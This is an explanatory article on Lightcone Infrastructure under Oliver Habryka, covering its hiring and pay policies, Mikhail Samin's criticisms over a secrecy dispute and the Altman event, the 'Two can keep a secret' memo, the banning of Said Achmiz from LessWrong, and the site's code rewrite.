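People who can work like this are hard to find, and Lightcone has added only about one a year to its core team. Habryka believes most mental skills are general, so he would rather hire a strong generalist than the best available person for a particular job. New generalists need basic programming skills and must be willing to learn everything else. Lightcone also looks for people who are very argumentative, who feel strongly about Yudkowsky's Sequences, and who have dedicated their careers to reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Candidates normally work a trial of one or two weeks, then another of one to three months, though both are negotiable.

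Almost everyone on the core team has managed everyone else on some project. Habryka often assigns a priority to two people, who spend many hours talking and thinking about it together. He spends much of his day walking from desk to desk to find out what is holding people up. Many staff routinely work 60 hours a week. In Habryka's view, a well-judged workload means about one all-nighter every six months. The team averages slightly fewer, so he thinks it should be a little more ambitious.

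This flexibility let a group of web developers renovate Lighthaven and later design AI 2027. It also limits whom Lightcone can recruit. The work is full-time and in Berkeley, which rules out people who can't uproot a family or a partner's career. Being foreign is less of an obstacle because Lightcone sponsors visas. In 2021, four-fifths of the team were not American.

### Pay

In 2021, when Habryka advertised the rule of paying 70 percent of an industry salary, pay started at $150,000, and someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere would get $315,000. He had not yet decided how to determine the industry salary, but thought he might ask a third party for an estimate or negotiate. He also told people with an offer from Lightcone to look seriously at their other options before accepting.

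The policy started a long argument. Critics said that most charities pay less because they are poor, while effective altruism at the time seemed to have about $5 million for every active member. One compared the pay cut to a "hazing ritual" that made people prove their loyalty. Supporters replied that it kept out applicants who only wanted the money. Someone else thought $150,000 was plenty to live on in the Bay Area, and was told that it's normal to want to buy a house and raise children.

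One defender gave the analogy of two neighbours who want a hedge between their gardens. One of them is a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour, but since the landscaper will enjoy the hedge too, a fair rate for planting it may be less. A critic answered that if the hedge benefits many other people, everyone who benefits should contribute, the landscaper should get the full rate, and any donation should be voluntary. The critic has the better argument about fairness, since a lower risk from AI would benefit everybody. But it works only if the beneficiaries pay, and Lightcone could not count on that after FTX collapsed in 2022.

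In late 2024, a reader suggested that Lightcone halve its salaries. Habryka replied in the comments on *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that it already had. For the previous six to eight months, staff had earned half their usual pay on average, while he had taken no salary and had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. Usual pay was 70 percent of what staff could earn elsewhere, so they were now earning about 35 percent. He did not think the lower pay could last, and he expected to lose people over it or end up encouraging them to leave.

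The average salary at full pay, about $190,000, implies that a typical core team member could have earned about $270,000 in industry. Habryka said that Arnold did the rationality training, which the same reader had questioned, in his own time or bought himself out of his job to do it. For some weekend workshops, for example, Arnold took two days off and handed over about $1,500 in profit.

In December 2025 Habryka reported that pay had been drifting below 70 percent because Lightcone had not raised salaries for quite a while. The policy also caps pay at around $300,000 to $400,000, which matters more as AI companies raise programmers' pay. One reader put the pay of senior technical staff at OpenAI at about $900,000 a year in cash and shares. Seventy percent of that would be $630,000, but because of the cap, a programmer who turned down such a job for Lightcone would take a pay cut of at least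 55 percent.

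## What do supporters and critics say about Habryka's leadership?

Much of the public praise for Habryka's leadership comes from people who know him or work with him. During Lightcone's late 2024 fundraiser, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that its standards of reasoning, integrity and honesty were perhaps the highest in its field. He expected it to be "consistently and transparently a force for good", and he and his wife gave $10,000. He was not yet on Lightcone's board but had joined it by December 2025, when Habryka reprinted his words.

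Zvi Mowshowitz ranked Lightcone first among all places to donate. He disclosed as conflicts of interest that he sits on CFAR's board, that his writing appears on LessWrong, and that he has long known everyone involved. He mostly praised the website and the campus, so his recommendation supports Habryka's leadership only indirectly. Still, he would trust Lightcone with more than ten times the roughly $3 million a year it costs to run.

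The most useful testimony may come from a commenter who had clashed with Habryka several times. The commenter had mixed feelings about Habryka gaining power, because the two have different values, but said he "takes extreme care to behave in good faith" and did not expect him to lie, cheat or steal.

The commenter was answering *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, by a former donor, Mikhail Samin (2025). Samin published the post on 2 November, while he was a resident at Inkhaven. He wrote that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals, that people regret having dealt with him, and that Lightcone is willing to serve the AI companies its donors oppose.

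### The Altman event

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at an event at Lighthaven. When Samin asked about it, Habryka said Lightcone would also rent the campus to AI companies that wanted to recruit people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. Samin contrasted this with the venue's website, which promises events that improve "humanity's long-term trajectory". He also said that donors object, citing the reactions of two people who had given money to keep Lighthaven open.

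Habryka agreed that he had said this, but replied that it depends on the size of the tax. He had in mind three or four times the usual cost of hosting such an event, or more. At a high enough price, he argued, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. A commenter pointed out that a company that agrees to the price presumably expects to gain. Habryka's argument is stronger if the claim is instead that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the company could do harm with the venue. He thought almost all donors would accept that trade at some price, and two unhappy donors aren't enough to disprove this.

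He also publicly defended inviting Altman to events such as the Progress Conference, and said he hoped Lighthaven would help people he considers harmful talk to others. One commenter had assumed that Lightcone merely failed to veto another organiser's choice, and thought worse of Habryka for endorsing it. The commenter argued that guests at such a conference assume good faith, and that Altman no longer deserved it. Another past donor welcomed the visit because the safety community might be able to influence Altman a little.

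### A request that came too late

Samin bases his charges about Habryka's character mainly on one conversation. He went to Lighthaven to discuss a project that he, Habryka and a third party were helping with, and he told Habryka some of the third party's plans. He hoped Habryka and the third party would coordinate, since both say they want to stop AI from killing everyone. He did not know how much Habryka distrusted the third party, whom neither man has named in the exchange.

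Soon afterwards Samin messaged Habryka to ask him not to act on the information except to coordinate with the third party. Habryka replied a week later: "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He added that he would not make the information public but would consider it in his plans. According to Samin, Habryka also said he had already told some people.

Samin accepts that, as far as he knows, Habryka never used the information against the third party and even spent hours talking to them. The two men disagree about what Samin asked for and what Habryka would have done if he had seen an opportunity.

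Habryka understood the request as a promise never to use the information against the third party's interests, which is much broader than keeping a secret. He said he didn't know how to keep such a promise, because everything he knows affects his plans. Samin replied that he had only wanted Habryka not to try to use the information against the third party.

Samin quoted a hypothetical example from Habryka's messages to show that Habryka would have done so. In it, Habryka and a colleague worry that the third party will enter some area of work. They consider rushing out a critical post about someone there, and agree that a person at the Centre for Effective Altruism who may be investigating the same individual should know. One commenter said Samin had confused "there is a case where I would do this" with "I would do this whenever I could". The logical point is fair, and Habryka repeatedly denied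 looking for ways to hurt people. But in his example he does favour sharing the information in a way that would hinder the third party. His colleague Ben Pace, who thought the mistake was Samin's, gave a similar account, in which Habryka got "a scoop" and felt free to use it in ways that would cause problems for the third party.

None of this proves that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals. In the example, he objects to the person because he thinks they have low integrity. Limiting that person's influence could serve the shared goal if he is right but would obstruct an ally if he is wrong, and readers can't tell which without knowing who the person is. Samin's claim that people regret dealing with Habryka has even less evidence, because Samin identifies only himself as an example.

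In the comments, Habryka explained his policy. He will agree to keep something secret after hearing it if he would have agreed beforehand. Otherwise the other person can offer something in return. If they don't, he uses his own judgment and may make a weaker promise, such as discussing the matter only with his team. He conceded that he had not explained all of this to Samin at the time. Samin said he would gladly have offered something reasonable in return. Habryka suggested that the closest thing to a deal would have been for Samin to acknowledge the burden and owe him "a really small favor". Samin answered that this would have worked, though Habryka had doubted it. They may have fallen out over something that a small favor could have settled.

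Samin took his standard of conduct partly from *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction by Yudkowsky, and was disappointed that Habryka had not read it. Matthew Graves, who had read it, replied that even the story's godlike characters would need to agree on such terms in advance, and that keeping information separate in one's mind is far harder for humans. But Jonathan Claybrough, a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, found the request reasonable if it meant making an ordinary effort, and thought "lol no" was a rude answer. Another reader, Joern Stoehler, became slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka.

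Samin's post soon had a score of minus 60. The score is weak evidence of the post's merits, partly because Habryka had urged readers to downvote both the post and Samin's comments. He said taking part in such threads was a heavy burden, but it is awkward for a site's head moderator to ask for votes against criticism of himself. He also suspected that Samin was retaliating, and complained of having only about three hours on a Saturday night to comment on a draft. Samin said he had published early because he didn't want to use writing skills he learned at Inkhaven against its organisers.

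The commenter who had praised Habryka's good faith also thought it spoke well of him that a resident could publish such a post without fearing retaliation. Samin has since renamed the post *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* and added that he is banned from Lighthaven and on a list that event organisers receive. He doesn't say what reason Lightcone gave, so it's unclear whether the ban was a response to the post. Habryka did, however, reprint Samin's main charges next to the endorsements in his December 2025 appeal for donations.

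Samin also passed on a friend's fear that Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong. Habryka said staff look at a conversation only when someone in it reports spam. Messages sometimes end up in error logs, and Lightcone has no special safeguard against staff seeing them there, but he could not remember ever reading one.

### "Two can keep a secret if one is dead"

Habryka asks his staff to be as wary of secrets as he is. In the memo "Two can keep a secret if one is dead", one of the Lightcone Principles, he tells them to share everything with at least one other person. Colleagues who know the state of a project can point out mistakes, see how hard everyone is working, learn each other's strengths and weaknesses, and take over if someone is away. He also tells staff to copy a shared address on emails to outsiders and bring a colleague to important outside meetings, because people tend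 not to pass on what they alone have heard.

The memo's rule on secrets is that "confidentiality should be avoided at substantial expense". Habryka thinks many organisations ask for it out of habit, as if it had no downside, and he wants staff to push back unless they see a good reason for it. If an outsider insists, staff should ask that at least two of them be allowed to know the secret. If the outsider refuses, they may still accept, but should treat keeping the secret as a burden.

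Habryka's reasons go beyond efficiency. He told Samin's readers that restrictions on information had caused most of the major failures around him in recent years. Samin guessed that he had learned this from the Centre for Effective Altruism and Leverage Research. Yet Pace said that Habryka keeps many secrets from him, sometimes without anyone having asked, and that this can be frustrating.

The policy explains much of the quarrel. Someone who follows the memo would naturally tell colleagues what Samin had said and resist a later request for secrecy. But the memo is about sharing information so that colleagues can work well together, and it gives no guidance on using a visitor's information against someone else. Samin's main complaint is about such use, and he could have made it even if Habryka had told nobody.

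Samin also argued that people with unusual rules about secrets should warn others before they talk. Habryka puts the burden on whoever wants the secret kept. Samin has the better argument, because Habryka can give a warning in one sentence, while a visitor can't take back what they have said. The memo could not have served as that warning, since Habryka published it after the conversation.

### Banning Said Achmiz

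As head moderator, Habryka makes the final decision on who may write on LessWrong. In his best-documented ban of 2025, he excluded Said Achmiz, one of the site's most prominent critics, for three years. He announced the ban on 22 August in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

Achmiz had built a website for Yudkowsky's Sequences and GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong. Pace thought Achmiz had done more to keep LessWrong alive than anyone outside MIRI and Lightcone. Raymond Arnold agreed that this work was significant but believed people complained about Achmiz more than any other user. Habryka estimated he had spent around 100 hours on Achmiz almost every year for seven years.

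In *Banning Said Achmiz*, Habryka wrote that Achmiz would typically ask a short question implying that the author had been negligent, then dismiss the author's long answer. Habryka said that if someone asked Achmiz what standard he was applying, he would deny that he was judging anyone. Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment, so one persistent critic can wear out almost any author. He feared that LessWrong would slowly die if writers came to expect sneering, but he also credited Achmiz with protecting the site from the empty mutual praise of professional networks.

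The moderators tried milder measures before banning Achmiz. They warned him about eight years before the ban, and in 2023 limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka also suggested offering him $10,000 to $100,000 to change his style or comment less. The team encouraged authors to block users they didn't want commenting on their posts. When an author blocked Achmiz in July 2025, Achmiz and others called that author a coward. Habryka saw this as a return to the behaviour that had led to the 2023 limit. Achmiz denied that he had failed to learn something. He wrote that he understood the moderators but disagreed with them about how a forum should work.

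Habryka considered appointing a panel of judges but decided against it. He thinks panel members seldom work hard, because the result does not affect them, and that organisations favour panels mainly because they make decisions harder to attack. He wanted users to be able to argue with the person responsible. He promised to wait at least a few days before banning any established contributor and to encourage colleagues who disagreed to say so publicly. Achmiz had two weeks to defend himself in one comment thread.

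Habryka wrote that users who still object can leave, persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or persuade Lightcone's board to replace its chief executive. He chose the board's two independent trustees, which makes that last option a weaker check on him.

Reactions under the ban announcement were mixed. One commenter strongly approved of Habryka's openness and willingness to take responsibility, but was uncomfortable with banning someone "for being annoyingly critical". Another user quit in protest. A former reader said fear of Achmiz had been about an eighth of their reason for drifting away.

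Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, argued that criticism earns little thanks, so discouraging quick criticism would reduce the amount of criticism rather than improve it. Habryka replied that he writes more critical comments when he doesn't have to deal with threads like these. He had also argued that misconduct that is hard to catch deserves harsher punishment, because if moderators catch an offence half as often, the penalty must double to deter it equally. A commenter objected that moderators are also most likely to punish innocent people for such offences. Habryka agreed that his calculation had left this out.

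The most detailed criticism came on 30 May 2026, in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, from a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts on LessWrong. The friend pointed out that Habryka complained about Achmiz dismissing authors' answers, but didn't ask whether the answers deserved to be dismissed. As an example of a comment implying that the author has broken a social norm, Habryka cited one in which Achmiz quoted two passages from an essay on teaching and added only "Hm." The friend thought this comment made a relevant point, because the essay had offered skills from adventure stories as a model for teaching practical skills.

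The friend also objected to Habryka's suggestion that unhappy users go elsewhere, because in 2017 he had endorsed reviving LessWrong as the one place where the whole community could talk. The friend thought it would have been enough to let authors block Achmiz from their own posts.

Habryka's answer to that last point is that blocking works poorly if authors face public insults for using it. He is less convincing on the individual comments. A critic can be right and still drive away more good writing than the corrections are worth, but readers can't judge whether that happened if they hear only about the tone. One reader later said that LessWrong had become less valuable to them in the year since the ban, but wasn't sure how much of this the ban had caused.

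Another reader wrote that Habryka's team had "the mandate of heaven" as moderators, because most replacements would be much worse and the team had no pattern of serious ethical violations. Someone replied by asking the reader to imagine an OpenAI employee defending Altman in the same words. Trust in a leader is a reason to accept a decision one dislikes, but it doesn't show that the decision was right.

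### Rewriting the code

Habryka said the rebuild of LessWrong's code was controversial among his staff. He justified it by saying that the old code had become so tangled that AI programming assistants struggled with it, and that it made some of his speed targets very hard to reach. The team simplified much of the code and moved the site to Next.js, the software framework Lightcone uses for its other projects.

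The project took eight staff-months, nearly a tenth of a year's labour for a core team of seven. Habryka reported that the site was faster than ever and that AI assistants had much less trouble with the code, even allowing for how much they had improved. He gave no measurements and didn't explain what his staff had objected to, which may have been the cost, the timing or the choice of framework. He called the project "pretty expensive" and left open whether it was worth it.
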